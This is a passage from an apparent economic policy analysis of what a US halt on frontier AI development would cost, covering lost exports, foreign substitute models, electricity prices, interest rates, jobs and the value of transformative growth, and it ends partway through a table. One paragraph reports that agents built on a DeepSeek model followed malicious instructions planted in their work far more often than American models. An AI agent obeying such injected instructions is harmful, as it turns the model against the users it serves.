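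A halt then ends all these sales. If a foreign developer offers an equally good model at $12 a unit, Americans buy 8 billion units and their surplus falls to $32 billion. If the only substitute is instead a weaker open-weight model, which American cloud companies host for $7 a unit, and users value each unit at $4 less than before, they buy 9 billion units.

| Yearly gain to Americans | No halt | Equal foreign model at $12 | Weaker open model at $7 | No substitute |
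|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | $50 billion | $32 billion | $40.5 billion | none |
| Profit on sales at home | $40 billion | none | $9 billion | none |
| Profit on exports | $32 billion | none | none | none |
| Total | $122 billion | $32 billion | $49.5 billion | none |

With either substitute, users bear at most a fifth of the loss and producers the rest. The last column applies only if the law also withdraws the models that Americans already use.

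Actual profits are much smaller than this for now, because OpenAI has spent more on research than it earns. The country would mainly lose profits that its developers might have made later, which the fall in share prices already includes.

The size of those profits depends on whether customers treat models as interchangeable. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, describes great uncertainty about how much of the market "good enough" models will capture. If they capture most of it, competition will push the price in the example towards $6. A halt would then cost the country little profit, and its users could easily switch to another supplier. If the best model stays far ahead of the rest, the country would lose more profit and its users would find it harder to get a comparable replacement.

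### What American developers earn abroad

Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The two figures add up to about $135 billion, or 0.4 per cent of American GDP. Both scale up recent sales to a full year, so they exceed what the companies received over the previous twelve months.

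The foreign share of this revenue is harder to establish. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States, but use is a poor guide to revenue because a large company pays far more than someone with a free account. Microsoft, which sells mostly to businesses, earns about half its revenue abroad. If the two developers earn 40 per cent of their revenue abroad, their foreign sales are $54 billion a year.

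Losing those exports would cost the country about $22 billion a year, or 0.07 per cent of GDP, at the 40 per cent margin in the example. The loss is smaller than the $54 billion of exports because the country could use the chips, electricity and staff behind them for other work. The loss would grow with the market. OpenAI forecasts $840 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030. If foreigners again account for 40 per cent of it, that company's foreign sales alone would average about $67 billion a year.

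The business looks smaller in official trade statistics, which record foreign AI subscriptions under computer services, along with system design and other digital services. Knightley puts American exports in this category at about $22 billion and imports at $19 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and describes the figures as annualised. They are more likely to be quarterly totals, since these exports were already above $40 billion a year early in the decade.

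If the figures are quarterly, exports are running at $88 billion a year. Export volumes grew by 15 per cent in a year and import volumes by 7.5 per cent. Even if AI explained all this growth, which Knightley thinks is too generous an assumption, it would have added only about $6 billion a year to net exports, or 0.02 per cent of GDP. But the category may miss some sales. OpenAI and Anthropic both serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries, so part of the money may reach the United States as licence fees or as a foreign affiliate's profits.

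American households provide little of AI developers' revenue. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2 to 3 per cent of them pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. With about 130 million households, that comes to roughly $1 billion a year. Businesses must therefore provide most of the developers' domestic revenue, and they would be the main buyers of imported models.

If Americans moved half of the $81 billion they now spend with the two developers to foreign suppliers, imports would rise by about $40 billion. With $54 billion of exports also gone, the trade balance would worsen by almost $95 billion. But a halt would also reduce equipment imports. Knightley puts American imports of computers, chips and related goods at $60 billion a month, so the middle case's 15 per cent fall in orders would cut imports by up to $108 billion in the first year. The actual reduction would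 be smaller, because the $60 billion includes ordinary office computers. Equipment orders would also partly recover, while foreign customers who had switched suppliers might not return.

### Countries that already import their AI

People can use AI heavily in countries that build little of it. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 per cent in Singapore had used generative AI in the previous half-year, compared with 28 per cent in the United States. The estimates are approximate because they start from activity on Microsoft's own products, and they don't measure how much people got done. But they suggest that a country doesn't need a frontier developer at home for its people to adopt AI quickly.

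Refusing foreign AI could be expensive. In *Why full AI self-sufficiency would hold Asia Pacific back*, Mohanty compared five policies for the consultancy Oxford Economics. The most open relies on assurances from suppliers, while the strictest requires domestic ownership of everything from data centres to applications. Between 2025 and 2035, the strictest policy would cost Japan $149.7 billion more than the most open one, India $102.5 billion more and Singapore $29.1 billion more. Singapore's extra cost would be the largest relative to its economy, at 0.4 per cent of GDP over the period.

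Beyond these direct costs, Mohanty estimates that companies would adopt AI three to five years later, and that adoption would then stay lower than it would otherwise have been, because of higher prices and less choice. The estimated loss of output by 2035 is $58.2 billion for Japan and $54.7 billion for India. Each loss is about 0.1 per cent of GDP if the figures are totals for the whole period, but Japan's is about 1 per cent if they cover 2035 alone.

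The direct costs mostly don't apply to a halt, because a country that had banned frontier development would not be building a replacement. The lost output is a better guide to what users would lose if they could not buy from abroad, but it is probably too high for a ban on foreign models alone, because the strictest policy also excludes foreign data centres and software.

Mohanty's comparison also depends on the global frontier continuing to advance without the importing country's help. That is a fair assumption for Singapore but not for the United States, because a US halt would stop most frontier work.

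### Who would sell to the United States

American developers might keep most of their customers at first, because their existing models would still be the best available. Their closest competition comes from China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Those models trail the frontier by about four months, so they would catch up with the last American models in about eight months if foreign progress slowed to half its previous pace.

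The gap looks wider on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi reported a score of about 46 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it presented as the leading open-weight model. Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known developer, trailed the leading Chinese models in 2025. Google DeepMind does work in London, but Congress could stop that work through the company's American owner.

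Some American companies already use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was fast and cheap. Airbnb can do this without sending money or data to China, because anyone can download the open versions of Qwen and run them on American servers.

That arrangement might not survive an American halt. A developer in second place can win users from the leader by publishing its model's weights, but once it takes the lead, it has more to gain from charging for access. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed. If Chinese developers took the lead and stopped publishing their best models, American companies would have to buy access to them as a service, probably from servers outside the United States.

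### Foreign models under the Sanders–Casar bill

The bill might prevent such purchases anyway. The pause's ban on deploying unreleased covered systems, as The Standard describes it, would apply wherever they were trained, so an American bank apparently could not adopt a large model that a Chinese developer finished after the pause began. A court might allow it if the developer had released the model in China first, because the model would no longer be "unreleased" when it reached New York, but the bank still could not fine-tune it.

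After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide. A foreign developer would therefore have to let American officials inspect its model, which it might refuse to do or its own government might forbid. The permanent ban would cover acquiring superintelligence as well as building it, so Americans could not import it.

Smaller models would stay legal, and some of them are very good. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each word fragment, and the training computation depends on the smaller number. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments, so the usual rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the bill's limit. Americans could import new models of this size, fine-tune them or train their own.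 Those models would improve as training methods did, unless the new department lowered the threshold.

The right to use larger foreign models could still be worth a lot. By the earlier estimates, access to foreign open-weight models would shorten American companies' lag after a three-year halt by about 1.2 years. In the middle case, this would save about $40 billion of output in the third year. Permitted small models would provide part of that saving even if importing large ones were illegal.

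The bill's sponsors still have reason to restrict imports. American customers who bought the newest Chinese models would help fund the development that Sanders and Casar's proposed export controls are meant to slow. But the better those controls worked, the fewer advanced models there would be to import.

### What happened when access stopped

The best-studied interruption was in Italy, where the data-protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made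 more use of tools that get round internet blocks, such as Tor.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's later study of more than 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes a fall of that size look doubtful. For a short time after the ban, less experienced Italian programmers wrote more and better code than before. Experienced ones became less productive, but only at routine tasks.

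Investors seemed to expect serious damage. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies with high exposure to generative AI returned about 9 per cent less during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Four weeks without a chatbot can't explain a gap that large, because losing an entire month's profit would lower the value of a company worth 20 years of profit by only 0.4 per cent. Investors may have feared a lasting ban or stricter rules later, or other news may have hurt the same companies.

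Italy lost access to one chatbot four months after its release, and Italians could still use an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Bing. Many companies now build models into their own products. Although a programmer at home can get round a block, a bank can't lawfully run its fraud desk that way. Alternatives still help a great deal, as they did for most Fable 5 users during its 19-day suspension.

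Suppliers have also cut off foreign users for other reasons. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people or companies based in the European Union. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after new European sanctions, and restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated.

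Governments of importing countries have also blocked foreign AI. Italy's data-protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the chatbot for about two months, starting in February.

Sometimes the newest model isn't for sale to anyone. According to CNAS, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in April 2026 after the model found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. A country that depended on imports would have no say in such a decision and might have to defend its networks without the model that found the flaws.

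### The price of dependence

A foreign supplier without close rivals could raise its prices. If the supplier in the example charged $14 instead of $12, Americans would buy 6 billion units and their surplus would fall from $32 billion to $18 billion. About $12 billion of that loss would be extra payments to the supplier. When an American company raises its prices, the extra money is a transfer within the country, but these payments would go abroad and leave the country poorer. Older models that anyone can run would limit how much the supplier could charge.

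Occasional interruptions would probably cost less than higher prices. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that users lose access for three months, and that substitutes preserve half of the surplus they would otherwise lose. With an annual surplus of $32 billion, the expected loss is 32 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1, or $0.4 billion a year. Companies could reduce this loss further by keeping a tested open-weight model ready.

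A foreign government could do more harm by threatening to interrupt the supply of AI than by interrupting it, since it could use the threat to win concessions on tariffs or military bases. CNAS warns that if America's competitors gained a large share of the world's AI market, they could use other countries' dependence on them as economic leverage. After an American halt, the United States could become one of the dependent countries, and would lose much of the leverage it now has over others. This loss has no market price, but avoiding it is probably the strongest economic argument for keeping a frontier industry at home.

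Chinese models also raise security questions. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that AI agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The US government has an interest in this comparison because it wants customers to buy American models. Newer Chinese models may also be safer. Running a Chinese model on American servers would keep customers' data in the country, but it would not fix this weakness.

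CNAS recommends that the government assess the risks of Chinese models in the American market and limit Chinese firms' access where the risks justify it. American users lose little from such limits while they can buy better models at home, but after a halt the same limits could exclude the only suppliers still advancing the frontier.

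## Gains at home that offset the cost

A halt takes builders, electricity, chips and savings away from AI development, but most of them stay in the country, where other businesses can use them. How much this reduces the cost depends on how busy the rest of the economy is:

net loss of output = output lost in AI × (1 − share replaced by other work)

The replaced share is high at full employment, because other builders are short of electricians and quickly hire those who leave a cancelled data centre. In a slump it is low, because those electricians join others who are already out of work.

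In September 2026 the United States looked close to full employment. The Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates for the first time in three years, and mortgage rates had reached 7 per cent. An economist quoted in Mint's *The robust US economy powers through rate increases and rising bond yields* saw a growing risk of overheating. Two months later the outlook was less clear. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 briefly fell 20 per cent below its October record, and that investors doubted whether smaller cloud companies could keep raising money. If AI companies were already cutting back, a halt would stop less investment, but the people it put out of work would find fewer vacancies.

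### Investment that AI may have crowded out

Crowding out happens when one kind of spending uses up savings, workers or materials that other kinds need. Business investment outside technology has been weak enough to suggest that this is happening. Knightley found that this investment was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row, from late 2024 to early 2026, and thought the rush into technology had "effectively cannibalised" it. Pantheon Macroeconomics found that investment in computer and communications equipment was up 61 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, while investment in other equipment was down 17 per cent (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*).

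The economist Dean Baker argues in *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* (The National Memo) that AI projects are taking workers and materials directly from other projects, and that this now matters more than their effect on interest rates. Investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

Other causes also fit the timing of the fall in non-AI investment. Factory construction dropped as a 2022 subsidy programme for chipmakers wound down, and tariffs made imported machinery more expensive. The run of declines that Knightley describes ended in the second quarter of 2026, whereas it should have continued as the AI boom grew if AI were the main cause. A halt would probably revive only part of the lost investment.

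### How much AI adds to interest rates

The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which guides mortgage rates and company borrowing costs, rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. It peaked at 5.34 per cent, the highest since 2002. According to Baker, people generally believe that AI spending caused most of the rise, but he suspects that investors instead expected the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher.

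The case for blaming AI for higher government bond yields rests on how much technology companies borrow. The five largest builders of data centres sold less than $30 billion of bonds a year on average between 2020 and 2024, but more than $200 billion in 2026, according to The New York Times' *How the AI borrowing binge helps drive US government bond yields*. Many of these are long-dated bonds from companies with high credit ratings, so pension funds and insurers can buy them instead of government debt. The market strategist Ed Yardeni argues in Fortune (2026) that demand for AI bonds was so strong that the extra supply raised government yields rather than the premium companies pay over them. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, has also said the competition for capital is real, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is Big Tech borrowing so much for AI*.

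Most estimates of AI's effect on bond yields are smaller. Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge* reports that strategists at ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in US yields to AI. They think 70 per cent of that share comes from hopes of faster growth and only 25 per cent from corporate borrowing. The president of the investment firm PIMCO, Christian Stracke, blames AI's demand for capital, but in Bloomberg's *Pimco Says Treasury Yields Driven by Fed Bets, Not AI, for Now* (2026) the firm's strategist Lotfi Karoui attributes the rise up to May to the Iran war and the Federal Reserve. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that AI companies now pay a larger premium over government debt than they used to, which makes their bonds a poorer substitute for it.

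*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tested whether AI news had raised the neutral rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. It used four models that infer the rate from the prices of inflation-protected government bonds. The estimates rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points from their low points in 2020 and 2021, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points during the three-day periods around 26 major AI model releases. These releases provide news about what AI can do rather than how much its builders will borrow, and the data end in September 2025, just as that borrowing was speeding up. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the part of ING's estimate based on hopes for growth than against the part based on borrowing.

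The stock market falls of late 2026 were a rough test of what less AI spending would do. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) notes that long-term yields barely moved during the post-election fall in AI shares, and concludes that government deficits had pushed yields up. But a jobs report published around the same time showed payrolls growing more than twice as much as expected (Collection Industry News, *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street’s true fears about U.S. debt*). Such news normally raises yields, so it could have hidden a fall in yields caused by the sell-off.

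The ten-year yield fell by about 0.2 points in the week to 20 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread*. It had also fallen by 0.17 points during an October dip in AI shares, when a strategist quoted in The Business Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wakeup call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) said investors were less worried about crowding out. Frightened investors also buy government bonds for safety, so these falls don't show how much AI borrowing had added to yields.

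The savings from a halt depend heavily on which estimate is used. On ING's figures, corporate borrowing for AI explains a twentieth of the rise in yields, or 0.05 percentage points of a one-point rise. If a halt cut that borrowing by 15 per cent, in line with orders in the middle case, yields would fall by less than 0.01 points. If AI spending instead caused 0.8 points of the rise, the same percentage cut would lower yields by 0.12 points and save someone with a $400,000 mortgage about $480 a year. A halt would also lower yields by ending hopes of faster growth, but borrowers would then pay less because people expected the country to be poorer.

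### Electricity bills

The clearest estimates of what data centres cost other people come from PJM, the company that runs the electricity grid for 13 states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available when demand peaks, and customers pay for those promises through their bills. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) shows that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day in the auction for 2024–25 to $269.92 for the following year and $333.44 for 2027–28. The price in the most recent auction was $325.

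Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent market monitor, estimated data centres' share of the charges by recalculating the auction results without them. Its president told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction, and for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion from the last four. The $6.3 billion is about $94 for each of the region's 67 million residents, although businesses, including the data centres, pay much of it.

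Most of the extra cost came from data centres that PJM expected rather than ones already running. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) attributes $23.1 billion over three auctions to all data centres, and Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction* reports that expected growth accounted for $21.3 billion of that. A halt could stop some of these projects, but customers would wait years for the savings because the auctions have already set charges up to May 2029.

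A moderate fall in demand might not lower the price even then. The price in the 2027–28 auction hit a cap that PJM had agreed with Pennsylvania's governor, and Monitoring Analytics calculates that total charges would have been 60 per cent higher without the cap. The price would drop below the cap only if demand fell far enough to end the shortage.

Ending the shortage would be valuable. PJM bought about 6,500 megawatts less capacity for 2027–28 than it needed to meet its reliability standard. Its forecast of peak demand had risen by about 5,250 megawatts in a year, and PJM (2025) attributes nearly 5,100 of that to data centres. In the middle case, about 1.6 million H100 equivalents would sit idle worldwide. At 1.4 kilowatts each, idling them would free about 2,200 megawatts, equal to a third of PJM's shortfall, but many of these chips are outside PJM's region.

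High capacity prices mostly move money from customers to the owners of power plants, which Monitoring Analytics calls a "massive wealth transfer". The country as a whole would gain only by burning less fuel, building fewer plants and avoiding blackouts. A halt also couldn't undo most of the 50 per cent rise in the price of energy itself in 2025, because almost three fifths of that increase came from fuel and similar costs.

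### Memory chips and computers

Computer buyers compete with AI companies for parts such as memory. The high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips takes roughly three times as much silicon per unit of storage as ordinary memory, so manufacturers that switch to it make much less memory for laptops and phones. In January 2026 TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55 to 60 per cent in one quarter.

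American computer prices had fallen for decades, but Baker notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. He attributes the increase to demand from AI, though tariffs may also have contributed.

The United States imports most of its computers, so a fall in their price would be a gain for the country and not just a transfer between Americans. Imports of computers, chips and related goods total about $720 billion a year. If a quarter of these imports go to buyers outside AI and a halt lowers their prices by 3 per cent, those buyers would save about $5 billion a year. But the American chipmakers Nvidia and Micron would earn less on their sales abroad.

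### Builders and engineers

Construction workers should find new work fairly easily in a busy economy. Baker cites widespread reports that businesses can't find enough of them, partly because the government has deported many. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association with an interest in making the shortage look serious, estimated that the industry needed 349,000 extra workers in 2026. Electricians could move to factories, hospitals or the power grid with little retraining, but the vacancies might be hundreds of miles away. Knightley found that construction spending was still growing only for data centres and power stations.

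Researchers are harder to place in new jobs at their old pay, as was assumed in the earlier estimate of $4 billion a year in lost output. Some of them might contribute more to the country than their new salaries reflect, because other people learn from them. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that when AI professors left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, their universities' graduates founded fewer AI start-ups. A halt might send some researchers back to teaching, though the study doesn't show that their return would reverse this effect.

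Engineers and chips could also move to robotics. McCluskey predicts on Bayesian Investor that a pause would barely slow the economic gains from robots, because they already have nearly enough general intelligence and would no longer compete with AI training for resources. He is only moderately confident, and a pause that covered the large models inside robots would prevent some of the gain.

### When a race costs more than it is worth

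The calculations so far treat a developer's spending as worth at least what it costs. That may be false in a race, where part of the winner's reward is profit that a rival would otherwise have earned. A developer doesn't subtract its rivals' losses from its own gains, so it may spend more than society gains.

Suppose a developer expects an extra $1 billion of training to bring in $2 billion of profit before the cost of training, but $1.6 billion of that would otherwise have gone to its rivals, so only $0.4 billion is new. If users gain another $0.3 billion from getting a better model sooner, society spends $1 billion to gain $0.7 billion. The developer still goes ahead because it expects to be $1 billion better off.

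The answer depends on how much users and other companies gain. If users in the example gain $1 billion, society gains $1.4 billion and the spending is worthwhile. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) found that these gains are usually larger than the losses to rivals. It estimated that research by American companies between 1981 and 2001 returned about 55 per cent a year to society and 21 per cent to the companies that paid for it, which implies that companies do too little research.

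Frontier AI may be an exception, because a handful of developers sell similar products and repeat much of the same work. The investment manager Todd Schoenberger told CNA that AI companies seemed to be trying to outspend each other without showing that the spending was worth it. But the companies also give away a lot of value by publishing methods and offering older models cheaply.

A country that leaves the race on its own has less to gain than the world would if the race ended. If half of the $1.6 billion in the example comes from foreign rivals, the country gains $1.5 billion from spending $1 billion: $0.4 billion in new profit, $0.8 billion taken from those rivals and $0.3 billion for its users. It therefore gains more than it spends, even though the spending is wasteful for the world.

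### Jobs that AI might displace

Employers now commonly cite AI as a reason for redundancies. Knightley cites figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which AI accounted for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24 per cent of the total. It had been the leading reason for five months in a row. The consultancy warns that these figures partly reflect fashion, since mentioning AI can please investors. Unemployment among recent graduates aged 20 to 24 was 9.7 per cent in July 2026, compared with 2.7 per cent for all graduates, but young people always have more trouble finding work.

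The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment among young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of ADP payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford University. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. They compared workers within the same companies, so the result can't just reflect weak business at some of them. By their August 2026 update the gap had grown to 19 per cent, though they found no widespread displacement across the workforce.

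Other studies find little or no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1 per cent. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. Critics of the Stanford work note that technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and began cutting back in 2022, when interest rates rose. Both sets of findings can be true, because a problem concentrated among new graduates in a few occupations would hardly show up in a national average.

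A halt might save some workers from redundancy, which can reduce their earnings for decades. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter found that established male workers caught in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the following decades when unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years' when it was above 8 per cent. If a halt saved 10,000 such workers earning $80,000 from redundancy, they would avoid losses of about $1.1 billion at the lower unemployment rate and $2.2 billion at the higher one. Part of that would be a transfer from customers and shareholders, who gain when a company does the same work with fewer people. Builders and researchers whom the halt put out of work would suffer similar losses.

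### Damage from AI incidents

There is no reliable estimate of the total damage that AI systems cause through hacking, fraud and mistakes. For scale, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024 and cost the 500 largest American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, though AI was not involved. If a halt prevented one comparable incident every five years, it would save about $1 billion a year.

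A halt might prevent some losses from AI-enabled attacks and AI accidents, depending on which models cause them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. That model was already on sale, and a ban on new training would not remove it. A halt could prevent accidents during the training and testing of new models. It could also prevent attacks that need a more capable model, at least until foreign developers built one. But it could make some attacks worse if defenders had to manage without newer models, or if developers could not retrain old ones to fix a flaw. A halt might also reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which is a separate and potentially much larger benefit.

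### Stopping training or limiting use

A ban on new training alone would free researchers and the chips they use for other work. It would save much less electricity, because chips moved from training to inference still draw power. By making chips cheaper to rent, it could even speed up the adoption of existing models, and the job losses and misuse that come with them.

Protecting today's jobs would require limits on how companies use finished models, and those limits would also sacrifice the productivity gains that most proposed halts are meant to preserve. A moratorium on data centres would free construction workers for other work and limit growth in power demand.

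### Setting the gains against the loss

In the middle case, companies cancel $126 billion of orders in the first year. American builders and suppliers lose $32 billion of production, which frees the resources they would have used, and $34 billion of research computing sits idle. The idle chips can't be put to other work, but electricity and other running costs were about 12 per cent of what they earned, so about $4 billion of those resources also become available. In total, other businesses can use resources worth about $36 billion.

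The table assumes that, at full employment, other work replaces three quarters of that $36 billion and computers for other buyers become 3 per cent cheaper. In a slump, the assumed figures are a fifth and 1 per cent. For later years, the table uses the earlier estimate that the missing equipment would have earned $17 billion a year after depreciation. It also assumes that the same share of the unspent $126 billion, three quarters or a fifth, goes into other investments that earn 7 per cent.

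| | Full employment | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| **First year** | | |
| Lost production and research computing | −$66 billion | −$66 billion |
| Other work by the released resources | +$27 billion | +$7 billion |
| Cheaper imported computers | +$5 billion | +$2 billion |
| Net loss | $34 billion | $57 billion |
| **Each later year** | | |
| Lost earnings of missing equipment | −$17 billion | −$17 billion |
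| Earnings of other investments | +$7 billion | +$2 billion |
| Net loss | $10 billion | $15 billion |

The gains offset almost half of the first-year loss at full employment and about a seventh in a slump. They can't offset much more than half because most of the idle chips' value is lost no matter how busy other industries are. The replaced shares are assumptions, and each extra tenth replaced at full employment would reduce the first-year loss by $3.6 billion.

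Lower interest rates don't get a separate row because they are one of the ways other investment replaces AI investment, so adding them would count the same gain twice. Lower electricity bills would mostly be a transfer, and there is no good estimate of the rest. The evidence on jobs and incidents is too weak to support even a rough figure for a ban on training alone. Avoiding the waste from racing could be worth more than everything else in the table, but economists don't yet know whether frontier developers spend too much or too little.

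## Putting a value on gains from transformative AI

The largest cost of a halt could be delaying or losing a possible surge in growth from transformative AI. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) defines transformative AI as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The productivity estimates in earlier sections leave out such a surge because they extrapolate from the gains companies make from AI today. Even if a surge is unlikely, its expected value could exceed all the other costs of a halt. The same technology might also kill a great many people, so a full valuation has to include that risk as well as the growth.

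### The rules for an official analysis

American agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of their major regulations under Circular A-4, a set of instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Congress does not have to, so it could pass the Sanders–Casar bill without such an analysis. But regulations written by the new department under the law would normally need one. The requirement applies to regulations with costs, benefits or transfers of at least $100 million in any one year, according to the official guidance in *Regulatory Impact Analysis*. Even the low case in the earlier sections is many times that amount.

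The version of the circular now in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, but President Trump ordered it reinstated in January 2025, and OMB rescinded the newer version the next month, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes (2026), one of OMB's reviewers for the 2023 draft, still supports a revision, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

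For AI, the most important difference between the versions is the discount rate, which converts future gains into today's money. The 2003 circular tells agencies to use both 3 per cent, for effects on people's consumption, and 7 per cent, for effects on investment. The 2023 version used 2 per cent, falling eventually to 1.1 per cent for the distant future, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell explains. A gain of $100 in 30 years is worth $55 today at 2 per cent, $41 at 3 per cent and $13 at 7 per cent. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, from an environmental research group, claims wide expert support for the 2 per cent rate. (The discount rates that OMB (2026) published in March are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and do not apply to regulations.)

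Government agencies value preventing deaths using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the figure American agencies use. The figure comes from people's choices about small risks, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay, and nobody knows how well it applies to the death of a whole population.

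When an agency can't quantify a benefit, it can use break-even analysis to work out how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. Sunstein (2024) describes a regulation on rear visibility in cars whose measured costs exceeded its measured benefits, with each life valued at $9 million. The Department of Transportation adopted it anyway, citing benefits it had not been able to price, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child.

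Graham introduced the 2003 rules in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*. The rules call for a formal analysis of probabilities when a regulation's effects exceed $1 billion a year. A halt would easily exceed that threshold, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes or growth surges from which to calculate the probabilities. Under the 2003 circular, agencies also focus on people in the United States and report effects on foreigners separately.

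Britain's equivalent is the Treasury's Green Book. Its 2022 edition discounts most effects at 3.5 per cent, with lower rates after 30 years, but uses 1.5 per cent for effects on health and life. A death prevented in 30 years therefore keeps 64 per cent of its value, compared with 36 per cent for extra output in the same year. However, British officials value a prevented death at about £2 million, roughly a quarter of the American figure.

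### How fast the economy might grow

Economists who take the possibility of a surge in growth seriously start from the fact that a country can't quickly produce more workers. If AI could do everything workers do, a country could use some of its output to build more AI, which would produce more output and better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu examined this argument in 2023 and found growth of around 30 per cent a year plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but they thought high confidence was unwarranted.

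Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, simulates how investment in AI could affect economic growth. Investors buy computing power, and better algorithms make it more effective. As effective computing power grows, AI takes over a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output and pays for more chips. Economic growth in the model can reach tens of per cent a year. This result depends on the assumption that enough computing power will eventually automate every task.

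In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumed growth of 10 per cent a year to study the trade-off between growth and risk. He did not derive the figure from a model of automation. After ten years of 10 per cent growth, an economy is slightly more than twice as large as it would have been at 2 per cent. At 30 per cent growth, it is about eleven times as large.

Sceptics expect the tasks that AI can't do to limit the gains from those it can. Suppose AI did for free the tasks that make up half of the economy's costs, but production still needed the other tasks in fixed proportion. Each unit of output would cost half as much, so output could double, but it would then stop rising. Acemoglu estimates a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years, assuming that AI takes over a much smaller share of the work. In 2021 William Nordhaus tested economic data for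 signs of an approaching surge in growth and concluded that one was not near, but his data end before the release of ChatGPT.

### A delayed gain and a lost one

A single sum shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose a surge would double the American economy ten years from now, adding $33 trillion a year from then on. The expected cost of delaying it is

cost of delay = p × (G ÷ r) × (1 + r)^(−10) × [1 − (1 + r)^(−D)]

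where p is the probability that the surge would have happened, G is the yearly gain, r is the discount rate and D is the delay in years. If the country never gets the gain, the term in square brackets becomes one. The table uses a probability of 10 per cent.

| Discount rate | Two-year delay | Ten-year delay | Gain lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5.3 trillion | $24 trillion | $135 trillion |
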